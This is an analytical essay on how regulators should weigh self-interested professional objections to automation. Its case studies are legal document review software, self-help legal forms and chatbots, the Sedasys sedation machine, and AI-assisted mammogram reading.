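A suspicious regulator may discount the same stake twice. Suppose it hears the inspector object, decides that the complaint is probably about jobs, and lowers its starting probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.15. It then applies the likelihood ratio of 1.19, which already allows for the inspector's stake, and arrives at 0.17. The regulator now thinks the box is safer than it did before the objection, although nothing the inspector said suggested that.

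Double discounting is easy to miss when several people handle the testimony. An adviser reads the union's submission, allows for its interest, and reports a probability of 0.34. The regulator lowers the figure again because it rests on the union's word. At the hearing, the owners remind everyone that the union's members would lose their jobs, and the figure falls once more. The regulator can prevent this by recording each reason for a discount when it is first applied and disregarding that reason if someone raises it again.

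Discounting testimony also doesn't lower the probability of harm estimated before anyone testified. A regulator who gives the union's objection no weight still faces a 0.30 probability that the box is harmful, which may be reason enough to require a trial.

The worse mistake is to exclude people with a stake altogether. In many occupations, nearly everyone who understands the work either does it for a living or sells something that would replace it. A panel without inspectors or manufacturers would be disinterested but might know very little about lifts. If its members were as likely to object to a harmless box as to a harmful one, their objections would have a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as those of the inspector who objects to everything, and he at least knows about the water in the pit.

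The regulator can look for people who know the work but have less at stake, such as retired inspectors, inspectors in cities that aren't considering the box, and engineers at the companies that insure lifts. None of them is perfectly neutral. Retired inspectors may be loyal to old colleagues, and an insurer would like extra safeguards that somebody else pays for. But their interests differ from the union's and from one another's, so if they agree with the union, its stake can't be the whole explanation for its objection.

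Testimony can also be useful as a lead even when it has almost no weight as evidence. The inspector's general warning moves the probability only from 0.30 to 0.34. But if he adds that the box will miss worn brakes on lifts installed before 1980, the regulator can include those lifts in the trial and check his claim without having to trust him.

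## Test on law: document review, self-help software and unlicensed advice

American lawyers have objected to software that sorts documents, software that fills in legal forms, and chatbots that answer legal questions. There is good evidence about document sorting and patchy evidence about forms, and the argument over chatbots continues.

### Reading documents for a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents the other side asks for. Lawyers used to find them by reading everything, and later by keyword search. In *technology-assisted review*, a senior lawyer marks a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the marks to rank the rest. The scoring date is February 2012, when federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), apparently the first court opinion to do so.

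Many lawyers thought that nothing could replace having a lawyer read every document. They assumed that lawsuits define relevance more precisely than ordinary searches do, that lawyers recognise it better than other people, and that this approach is the easiest to defend in court. Restated as a performance claim, their objection is that lawyers find more of the relevant documents than software does.

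Lawyers were poor judges of how much their searches found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers defending a large company. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals ran keyword searches on nearly 40,000 documents. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search continued until a lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge their relevance without knowing where they came from. On the 40 requests measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents.

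The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because they saw only the documents the searches returned, and 79% of those were relevant. The computer scientist Gerard Salton (1986) disputed Blair and Maron's conclusions, arguing that the searchers could have found more relevant documents if they had accepted more irrelevant ones. Even if he was right, the lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%.

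Reading every document has problems too. Peck cites a 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, in which two teams of professional reviewers read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams both marked only 28% of the documents that at least one of them had marked as relevant.

Peck also relied on a 2011 comparison by Maura Grossman, a litigator, and Gordon Cormack, a professor at the University of Waterloo. They used a government-sponsored contest in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. On five requests, they compared two teams that used software with law students and professional reviewers who had read samples of the same collection. A senior lawyer settled disputes over relevance. On average, the students and reviewers found 59% of the relevant documents, and 32% of their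 picks were relevant. The teams with software found 77%, and 85% of their picks were relevant, although people on those teams looked at only 1.9% of the collection.

If a case had 1,000 relevant documents, readers working at those rates would hand over 593 of them and nearly 1,300 irrelevant ones. A team with software would hand over 767 relevant documents and about 140 irrelevant ones. The difference in irrelevant documents is much too large to be chance, but the difference in relevant documents is less certain because the two methods found about the same share on three of the five requests.

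One of the two teams was from Cormack's own university, so he was scoring his own work. He and Grossman also chose those two teams out of eleven because they seemed the most likely to show that software could beat human reviewers. The study therefore shows what good software could do, but a lawyer buying an ordinary product in 2012 couldn't assume the same results.

Grossman and Cormack's analysis of the reviewers' mistakes is harder for the objectors to answer. They examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They attributed 65% of the rejections to plain error and found only 4% open to reasonable disagreement. One reviewer, asked for documents about destroying evidence, rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until eleven that morning. Most of these failures look like tiredness or inattention, although lawyers had defended reading as an exercise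 of judgement.

### What Peck approved

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* were women who accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. It estimated the cost of review at $5 a document, so reading them all would have cost $15 million. The plaintiffs had accepted the use of software but disagreed with MSL about how to use it. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, at a cost of $200,000. Judge Peck refused to fix a number before anyone had seen the results, calling the proposal a "pig in a poke".

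MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used to train the software, including those it had marked irrelevant. After seven rounds of training, it would check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected. Peck said he would order more rounds if the software's results hadn't stabilized by then.

Peck had published an article recommending the method four months before the opinion, and at the first hearing he joked that MSL must have thought it had died and gone to heaven when it drew him as the judge. The plaintiffs' technical consultant agreed that the method generally worked, but the consultant's firm was a keen supporter of it, so this wasn't a statement against interest. The conditions are more persuasive than either endorsement because they let the other side check the results.

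The plaintiffs wanted as many relevant documents as possible and had no review work to protect. MSL wanted to spend less. The junior and contract lawyers who stood to lose work reading documents were not parties to the case. Control of the review moved up to MSL's senior lawyers, who marked the documents used to train the software, and partly to the software vendors, who spoke at the hearings.

David Lola, a contract document reviewer, sued the law firm Skadden for overtime pay, which he could not claim if he had been practising law. He said he had merely sorted documents by other people's criteria. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed because, on his account, he "provided services that a machine could have provided", according to Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work*. In a similar case against another firm, the court found that a reviewer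 had used professional judgement, for example by commenting on whether documents were privileged, as Law and the Workplace's *Federal court says document review by contract attorney is exempt work* (2016) reports. The workers in these cases stood to gain by calling the work mechanical and the firms by calling it judgement, but in a dispute over automation the workers would have reason to call it judgement too.

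A regulator using the map of control in 2012 would have found that requiring a lawyer to read every document was stricter than the harm justified. The harm is that relevant documents stay hidden, and sampling the rejected documents reveals this whether a lawyer or software rejected them. The plaintiffs' request for an agreed standard of accuracy fitted the harm well, but Peck called it premature because nobody yet knew how many documents the software would find or at what cost.

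The incumbent swap leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose software had always sorted the documents, and a law firm proposed replacing it with readers who would find no more of the relevant ones, include many irrelevant ones, and look at fifty times as many. No client would pay for that. The swap also shows that Peck's conditions would have been sensible for human reviewers. If a firm had proposed replacing software with forty contract lawyers, the other side would surely have asked for a sample of the documents those lawyers rejected, yet few lawyers asked for one when human review was the custom.

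Later results supported both verdicts. The eDiscovery Daily Blog, which a software vendor publishes, quotes the contest's 2011 report as concluding that several teams using software had found about as many relevant documents as the contest could measure, at far lower cost than having people read the documents. This refuted the objection that software finds fewer relevant documents. It left standing the objection that the other side can't see how the software decides, which the conditions in *Da Silva Moore* answered.

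### Kits, forms and the lawyers' monopoly

American states forbid practising law without a licence, and many barely define what counts as practising law. *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (Rhode and Ricca, 2014) traces Deborah Rhode's research to the mid-1970s, when she was a law student working at a legal aid office in New Haven. The office had so many divorce cases that it accepted new ones only one day a month. Private lawyers charged the equivalent of $2,000 to $3,000 to complete three forms and attend a hearing that lasted four minutes on average. When the office prepared a do-it-yourself kit, local bar officials threatened to file charges, and the office abandoned the kit.

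The bar objected that unlicensed help hurts the people who use it. If so, there should be injured clients. *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (Rhode, 1981) surveyed the bar committees that enforced the rules against it. Their chairs reported 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints in 1979. Only 2%, about 24, came from customers and involved a specific injury.

A low number of complaints doesn't prove that unlicensed help was safe. A man whose will is defective may never find out, and his children may not know whom to blame. The bans may also have prevented harm by keeping bad helpers out of business. But the committees were asking for a ban with very little evidence of the injuries that would justify it.

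In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott found that complaints about unqualified practice in each area of law were roughly proportional to the amount of work lawyers did in it. This points to competition as a motive, since the same pattern would appear if lawyers complained wherever they met rivals. But it would also appear if unlicensed helpers made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

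In the summer of 2013 Rhode and Lucy Ricca surveyed enforcement officials again and received answers from 47 offices. Customers now made more of the complaints than in 1979, but in 42% of jurisdictions lawyers still made at least half. Of the officials, 84% called unauthorised practice a threat to the public and 78% called it a threat to lawyers, but 69% couldn't recall a single serious injury in the past year.

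Some officials made statements against interest. The ethics counsel to Virginia's state bar admitted that the bar had failed to show any harm from non-lawyers who prepare routine documents. The bar nevertheless held that LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online, was practising law without a licence. An official in Missouri said she didn't know how often unlicensed help went wrong or right, and that some non-lawyers' court papers were as good as lawyers'.

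The objection was true of immigration. Nearly all the officials who recalled a serious injury described immigration fraud, typically against an undocumented immigrant who paid a large sum and got nothing. Only 3% of the 103 court decisions that Rhode and Ricca reviewed concerned immigration, though prosecutors may have charged the worst offenders with fraud or theft instead. Another 30% concerned help with legal documents, where officials reported little harm.

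### The case against Quicken Family Lawyer

The program Quicken Family Lawyer asked users questions and filled in wills, leases and other forms. A Texas committee on unauthorised practice sued its publisher, Parsons Technology, and in January 1999 a federal court ruled that selling the program was unauthorised practice. The case depended on what counts as practising law, so the committee didn't have to show that the program had hurt anyone. The Texas legislature exempted such software the same year, provided the product carries a clear notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

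A class action against LegalZoom in Missouri ended in a settlement that let the company continue operating, and in 2013 South Carolina's Supreme Court held that its self-help documents were not unauthorised practice of law.

In January 1999, a regulator using the map of control would have noticed that the ban specified who could produce a will but not how good the will had to be, so no software could have complied, however accurate its forms. That is the clearest sign of a remedy that protects territory. The rules could also make documents worse. In many states, a form-preparation service could type up a customer's papers but couldn't correct an obvious error or say where to file them. Rhode (1996) noted in *Professionalism in Perspective* that virtually every reported decision had gone against services that gave customers any advice.

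The regulator would have concluded that the ban went too far and that a warning label, perhaps with a check of the forms, would protect buyers just as well. Fourteen years after the exemption, the officials in Rhode and Ricca's survey still knew of very little harm outside immigration. That conclusion was probably right, but the evidence is a count of complaints, which misses people who don't know they were harmed.

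The reversal test shows a lack of reasons in the same case. The committees opposed letting people without a licence give more legal help. But taken literally, many of the bans already cover accountants, estate agents and insurance agents, who can hardly advise anyone without mentioning the law, and few officials seem to want to prosecute them all. Nine jurisdictions told the American Bar Association that enforcement was inactive or nonexistent. The officials therefore had to justify the present limit on unlicensed help.

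They could seldom do so. Massachusetts courts decided that preparing a deed was practising law but preparing a settlement form was not. The staff attorney to Arkansas's committee saw the lack of a definition as an advantage because it gave the committee "leeway". These examples don't suggest that states worked out the boundary of legal practice by trial and error.

An unexplained line could still be a good one. The incumbent swap can't settle whether this one was, because it requires the defect rates of wills written by lawyers and of wills written by the program, and nobody seems to have measured either. A regulator relying on the reversal test in 1999 would have known that the committee owed an explanation, but not whether the software was safe.

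### Chatbots that give legal advice

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot advertised as the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and it may not claim without evidence that the product performs like a lawyer. The agency has no legal practice to protect, and the order fits the harm it alleged, since a rival with good test results could still make the claim. The order doesn't establish how often the chatbot's advice was wrong.

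Lawyers' best-known objection to AI is that it invents court cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris profiled in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), keeps a database of court decisions about filings containing material AI made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 4 June 2026 it was 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), an average of more than five new cases a day.

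The count isn't an error rate, because it isn't divided by the number of court papers written with AI. Judges have become more alert to fake citations and far more people now use AI to write court papers, so the count could rise even if the software became more accurate. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party alleged that AI was responsible but nobody confirmed it, and he leaves out fake citations that no judge has connected with AI. He has a stake too, because he sells a program that checks references. But anyone can download the list and read the decisions, so readers need not rely much on his word.

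Invented citations would be a stronger argument for the lawyers' monopoly if lawyers didn't file them too. In Britain lay people file most of them, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). But the report itself was about a senior crown prosecutor who had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a US federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations in three filings. Licensing gives a court someone to punish, but it evidently doesn't ensure that lawyers check their citations.

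Specialised research tools reduced the problem but did not end it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that look up real documents before they answer. Those products have since changed, so the figures need updating. The library also cites a 2026 change to one state's court rules, under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That rule fits the harm closely because it requires real, accurate citations regardless of who or what wrote the filing.

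The objection to invented citations passes the incumbent swap test. If legal research had always included occasional invented cases, and someone offered a method that cited only real ones, judges would accept it. The objectors are therefore not just defending what they are used to.

### Who answers for bad advice

The accountability claim is harder to settle. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that regulators should start with the rules that already govern human professionals, including licensing, duties of loyalty and care, and malpractice liability. It concedes that discipline would not carry over well, because the threat of losing a licence can make a lawyer careful but is unlikely to change how software behaves. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises a 2026 opinion piece that would instead place the duties on companies, requiring accuracy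 tests and records and making them liable for foreseeable harm. CLEAR is an association of licensing bodies, which would have more work if governments adopted the proposal. But the proposal regulates results and would let a good chatbot stay on the market.

A 2025 New York Senate bill, as introduced, would have made a chatbot's owner liable for damage caused by any substantive answer that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it, even if the owner had told users they were talking to a machine. Making owners pay for actual damage fits the accountability claim. But liability would depend on whether the answer was lawyers' work, which the states have never defined well, rather than on whether the answer was wrong.

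Bad legal advice can also hurt people other than the client. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer objected to the cost of answering her filings. Judges have a similar complaint, because checking citations to made-up cases leaves them less time for real ones. These third parties need separate entries on the map because neither the bar nor the AI companies speak for them.

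Utah has come closest to a trial. In 2020 its Supreme Court began letting approved companies sell legal services that would otherwise break the rules, if they reported data to a supervising office. Complaints of harm came to well under one per thousand services. Ricca was the office's first director, so she had a professional interest in its success. The figure covers services by lawyers as well as software. Like Rhode's counts, it may also be too low, because a client who misses a deadline on bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad. A regulator would learn much more by reviewing a random sample of the advice, as Peck required for rejected documents.

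For many users the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. For them, the swap would compare a tenant who has a chatbot with one who has nothing. Comparing the chatbot's error rate with a lawyer's would matter only for tenants who could afford a lawyer. There are no good figures yet for either comparison.

### Scoring the two methods

| Dispute and scoring date | Map of control | Score | Reversal test or swap | Score |
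|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer must read every document, February 2012 | Goes further than the harm requires | Right | Nobody would replace good software with readers | Right |
| Only lawyers may supply wills and forms, January 1999 | Goes further than the harm requires | Right, on weak evidence | The bar owes an explanation, but the swap has no figures | No answer |
| AI invents citations, 2023 | A duty to check fits the harm, and a licence alone does not | No answer yet | The objection is not status quo bias | Right |
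| Only lawyers may give the advice chatbots now give, 2026 | Goes further than the harm requires | Too early | No figures for a swap | No answer |

The map gets no score on citations because it predicted that a narrower remedy would work as well as a ban. Lawyers had a duty to check citations long before 2023, and judges have punished those who didn't, yet the count more than doubled in the first half of 2026. A ban might have done no better, since people can use a chatbot without telling the court.

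Neither method was wrong, but there are only four rows, and someone who knows how a dispute ended can easily apply a method so that it gives the right answer. The timing of the 2012 verdict also helped, because Grossman and Cormack had published their comparison the year before. Without it, the swap would have had much weaker figures for both sides.

A regulator who ran the swap in 1984 would probably have made a mistake. Suppose the choice were between keyword searches and paying people to read all 40,000 documents in the lawsuit Blair and Maron studied. The lawyers would have reported in good faith that the searches found 75% of what they needed, so the searches would have looked like a bargain whichever method was already in use.

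## Test on medicine: sedation machines and the reading of mammograms

Regulators make manufacturers run trials of risky medical devices, so people arguing over machines in medicine often have better data than the lawyers had. In the United States, anaesthesiologists campaigned against a sedation machine that could have taken over some of their routine work, while radiologists accepted software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Large studies later found that the mammogram software did little or no good.

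### Who may give propofol

In the 2000s, American patients usually had colonoscopies under one of two kinds of sedation. A nurse could give midazolam and an opioid, directed by the gastroenterologist doing the procedure, or an anaesthesia professional (a doctor or a nurse with advanced training in anaesthesia) could give propofol. Propofol wears off faster, but a dose that makes one patient drowsy can make another unconscious and stop their breathing, and unlike midazolam and opioids it has no antidote. Its label therefore restricted its use to people who were trained in general anaesthesia and not also doing the procedure.

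In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to delete that restriction. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005), the only witnesses at the hearing that November were three anaesthesiologists, all of whom wanted to keep the restriction. One of them ran a company that supplied anaesthesia services to clinics. AORN's *Dueling Over Propofol* warned that if the label changed, anaesthetists "could be squeezed out of GI procedures" (examinations of the gut).

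The gastroenterologists had evidence and interests of their own. In a joint *Position statement* (2009), four American societies of gut and liver specialists counted 460,651 reported cases in which people without anaesthesia training had given propofol for these procedures. Three patients died, about one in 150,000. All three were already seriously ill and had an upper endoscopy, in which the doctor passes a camera down the throat. The societies put the cost of an anaesthesiologist at $150 to $1,500 or more and saw no proven benefit for healthy patients. But they conceded that no study of these procedures had compared propofol given by anaesthesia specialists with propofol given by others, and clinics where a patient had died may have been less willing to publish. Two of the statement's authors consulted for Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company that was developing a sedation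 machine.

The FDA denied the petition in August 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010) quotes the agency's finding that the warning was "warranted and appropriate" given the drug's risks. The agency also thought those risks justified the extra cost.

### How Sedasys worked

Ethicon's machine, Sedasys, was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol to healthy adults without an anaesthesia professional. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the doctor or nurse entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes. It then tracked oxygen, breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient, by sound and vibration, to squeeze a handset. If the patient was slow to respond, the machine limited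 any increase in the rate. When blood oxygen fell to about 92%, the machine paused the drug and restarted it at a lower rate. If oxygen fell much further or breathing stopped, the drug stayed off until a clinician restarted it.

Sedasys could reduce the dose but never raise it, and Lin, La Selva and colleagues thought many people had misunderstood this (*One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, 2017). The machine's weak point was a button that gave an extra dose. If a patient had stopped breathing, the machine warned staff against pressing the button but still delivered the drug if they did. In the company's main trial, staff used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies.

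In 2007, that trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight American centres to either Sedasys or midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main measure combined how often, how far and how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. In colonoscopy, Sedasys patients averaged 17.8 on this measure, against 98.8 for the other group. The difference in upper endoscopy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

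| Result | Sedasys | Midazolam and an opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy patients with a marked fall in oxygen | 5% | 15% |
| Upper endoscopy patients with a marked fall in oxygen | 12% | 17% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |
| Patients who slipped into general anaesthesia | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 |

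The last three rows mattered most to the objectors, and the trial was too small to settle any of them. If both methods were equally likely to put a patient under general anaesthesia, a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would still occur about one time in five. By the rule of three, no deaths in 496 patients rules out only death rates above about one in 165.

### Refusal and approval

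On 28 May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions. It voted 10 to 0 for the condition that one trained person in the room do nothing but watch the patient and the machine. It also asked for training in managing a blocked airway and for a controlled launch with a follow-up study. One member proposed leaving upper endoscopy out of the approval, but nobody seconded the motion.

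The FDA's device centre refused anyway, in February 2010, and issued a formal denial that October. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of the appeal, sets out both sides. The centre called the episodes of deep sedation a "serious safety signal". Ethicon replied that none of the five patients who entered general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or lost oxygen. The centre said nobody had tested the proposed training, and Ethicon answered that the trial had, because the trial's staff had received training first.

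They also disagreed about the comparison group. The centre wanted a trial against propofol given by people trained in general anaesthesia, while Ethicon wanted a comparison with midazolam, which its machine would replace. According to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, the company complained that the agency had never raised this before the refusal. The right comparison depended on how a clinic already sedated its patients. A clinic that used midazolam would learn what it needed from Ethicon's trial, but one that already paid an anaesthesiologist for each patient would learn nothing about what it was giving up. The largest advertised savings came from clinics of the second kind. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost at $2,000 per procedure without the machine and $150 to $200 with it. The first figure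 is higher than the range the gastroenterologists had given.

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, three years after Europe and Canada. Clinics could use it only if an anaesthesia professional was on site and free to help, and only after staff had completed training developed by an independent third party. Ethicon could get the first restriction lifted by passing two studies. One would follow 866 patients, and a single failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the restriction in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to show with 99% confidence that anaesthesia professionals had to step in for no more than one patient in 1,000.

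Ethicon had a great deal to gain from the machine, with a potential American market that Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put at 15 million procedures. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) announced that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". The FDA's summary from the same month lists more frequent oversedation as the machine's main risk. The company could defend its claim, since low oxygen is a danger of oversedation and the machine did make low oxygen less of a problem, but a hospital manager would probably have thought it meant that fewer patients were oversedated.

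### Which objections were about safety

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told the panel that there was too little safety data, that the machine's measurements of oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide had limits, and that the machine could neither prevent nor manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. These are claims about performance, and the trial supported two of them, since there was little data and some patients did lose consciousness. The FDA's device centre, which has no anaesthesia work to protect, gave much the same reasons for refusing approval. Regulators have their own reasons for caution, but the objection was clearly principled as well as self-interested.

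Professional territory becomes an issue in the proposed remedy. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004) holds that involving an anaesthesiologist is "optimal" for every patient who has anaesthesia. It adds that where this isn't possible, whoever gives propofol should be able to rescue a patient who becomes too deeply sedated. A trained nurse could meet the rescue standard, and an independent examiner could test whether she had, but the first standard can be met only by an anaesthesiologist.

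The nurse anaesthetists' association (AANA) and the anaesthesiologists adopted a joint statement that reserved propofol for people trained in general anaesthesia (AANA 2004). The two groups were old rivals. Since 2001 American states have been able to opt out of a federal rule that a doctor must supervise nurse anaesthetists who treat Medicare patients. The two associations have fought over the choice state by state, and both have produced research. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell 2010) compared Medicare patients in states that had opted out with those elsewhere and found no increase in deaths or complications. The AANA paid for the study.

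The anaesthesiologists thought nurse anaesthetists needed a doctor's supervision, but then joined the nurse anaesthetists in arguing that endoscopy nurses should not give propofol at all. Both positions could be right, because nurse anaesthetists have far more practice than endoscopy nurses at keeping an unconscious patient breathing. But both also protect the anaesthesiologists' work from their nearest rival. A regulator mapping the dispute in February 2010 would have found that the alleged harm was a patient who stops breathing with nobody able to help. Keeping someone in the building who can rescue the patient addresses that harm, while requiring an anaesthesia professional to give the drug to every healthy patient goes further.

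The incumbent swap gives a less definite result. Suppose Sedasys had always sedated colonoscopy patients, and a hospital now proposed to have nurses give midazolam instead. On the trial's figures, three times as many patients would suffer a marked fall in oxygen, and perhaps fewer would become too deeply sedated. An anaesthesiologist who accepts nurses giving midazolam but rejects the machine has to explain why, and can point out that midazolam has an antidote. That reason would be just as good if the machine had come first. But the swap doesn't show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthesiologist, because the trial didn't include anaesthesiologists.

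### What the record in use can show

Few hospitals bought Sedasys. In 2015 Ethicon recalled the control units because cleaning methods not in the instructions were degrading the plastic. RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* lists 14 units, and ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* mentions four states.

Most of the evidence from use comes from the Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, where Lin and colleagues sedated 2,677 colonoscopy patients with the machine in the year starting September 2014. Patients left the recovery room after 31 minutes on average, compared with 45.6 minutes for the previous year's patients, who had received midazolam. In 20 cases, the patient's oxygen level fell slightly, and staff lifted the patient's chin and cut the dose. Two patients needed less than a minute of help breathing with a mask. A doctor called an anaesthesiologist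 for one of them, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to do anything.

Lin and colleagues reported no serious sedation-related events, but two events met their own definition of serious, which included any that required mask ventilation or an emergency call to anaesthesia staff. They also couldn't extract complications for the midazolam patients, so there is no rate to compare. Five of the authors consulted for the machine's maker. Two authors worked in the hospital's anaesthesia department, and one of them, Wade Weigel, did not consult for the maker. His support for the machine is the kind of disagreement within a threatened group that a regulator should look for, although his department's arrangements may have left him with little to lose.

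Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in March 2016. In Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, a spokeswoman said the company was concentrating its investment on high-growth products. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions poor sales and strong resistance from anaesthesiologists. Becker's ASC's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* reports that their society had set up a committee after the approval and planned talks with the company about supervision and training. A simpler obstacle was that clinics would have had to buy the machine, while patients and insurers would have saved the anaesthesia fee, and the FDA still required an anaesthesia professional on site.

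Poor sales are no evidence about safety. Two studies could have shown whether the restriction was necessary, but the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated, so the question remained unanswered.

The Seattle hospital carried on without the machine. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) describes nurses giving propofol by a procedure adapted from the one for Sedasys. Four of 3,331 patients needed brief mask ventilation, compared with eight of 3,603 on the machine, a difference that chance could easily explain. The nurses' patients also recovered a few minutes faster. So the machine's main contribution may have been its dosing rules and training, which nurses could use without it. That result weakens Ethicon's case as well as the anaesthesiologists'.

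The same figures lend some support to the panel member without a seconder. The 3,603 patients seem to be the 2,677 colonoscopy patients plus about 900 who had an upper endoscopy. If so, six of the eight mask ventilations happened during upper endoscopies, at nearly nine times the colonoscopy rate. The original trial had also found no clear benefit in upper endoscopy, and all three deaths in the gastroenterologists' count had occurred in those procedures.

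### Software that radiologists welcomed

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and in the United States one radiologist usually reads it. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The radiologist read the image, and the software then marked spots that might be cancer for the radiologist to check again. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for its use from the early 2000s. By 2008 radiologists were using the software on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

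Early evidence for mammogram-reading software looked good. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey had radiologists read 12,860 mammograms first without the software's marks and then with them. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, and the share of women called back for more tests from 6.5% to 7.7%. This design could count the cancers the software added, but it couldn't show whether radiologists looked less carefully because they knew the software would check after them.

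*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from ordinary practice at 43 centres, seven of which adopted detection software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, false alarms rose from about 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

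*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) answers the objection that the software was old and its users new to it. The study covered more than 625,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found 83.3% of cancers when they used it and 89.6% when they didn't. They may have used it for different patients, which could explain some of the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with a benefit. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the software. Medicare stopped paying separately for it in 2017.

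Radiologists had little reason to object. The software left them in charge of every decision, brought in an extra fee, and offered some protection if a patient later sued over a missed cancer. Most of them probably believed it helped, but they gave up nothing by accepting it, so their acceptance was weak evidence that it did. The incumbents and the manufacturers gained, the insurers paid, and women who had unnecessary biopsies had no organisation to speak for them when the decision was made.

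### AI that replaces a reader

Newer software can take over some of the reading. In much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain with a shortage of radiologists. The largest randomised trial of an alternative is MASAI, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång of Lund University. It assigned about 106,000 women in south-west Sweden, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to the usual two readers or to AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on the riskier images.

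According to the trial's 2025 report in *The Lancet Digital Health*, radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. With two readers, they found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. The false alarm rate was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% with two readers, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

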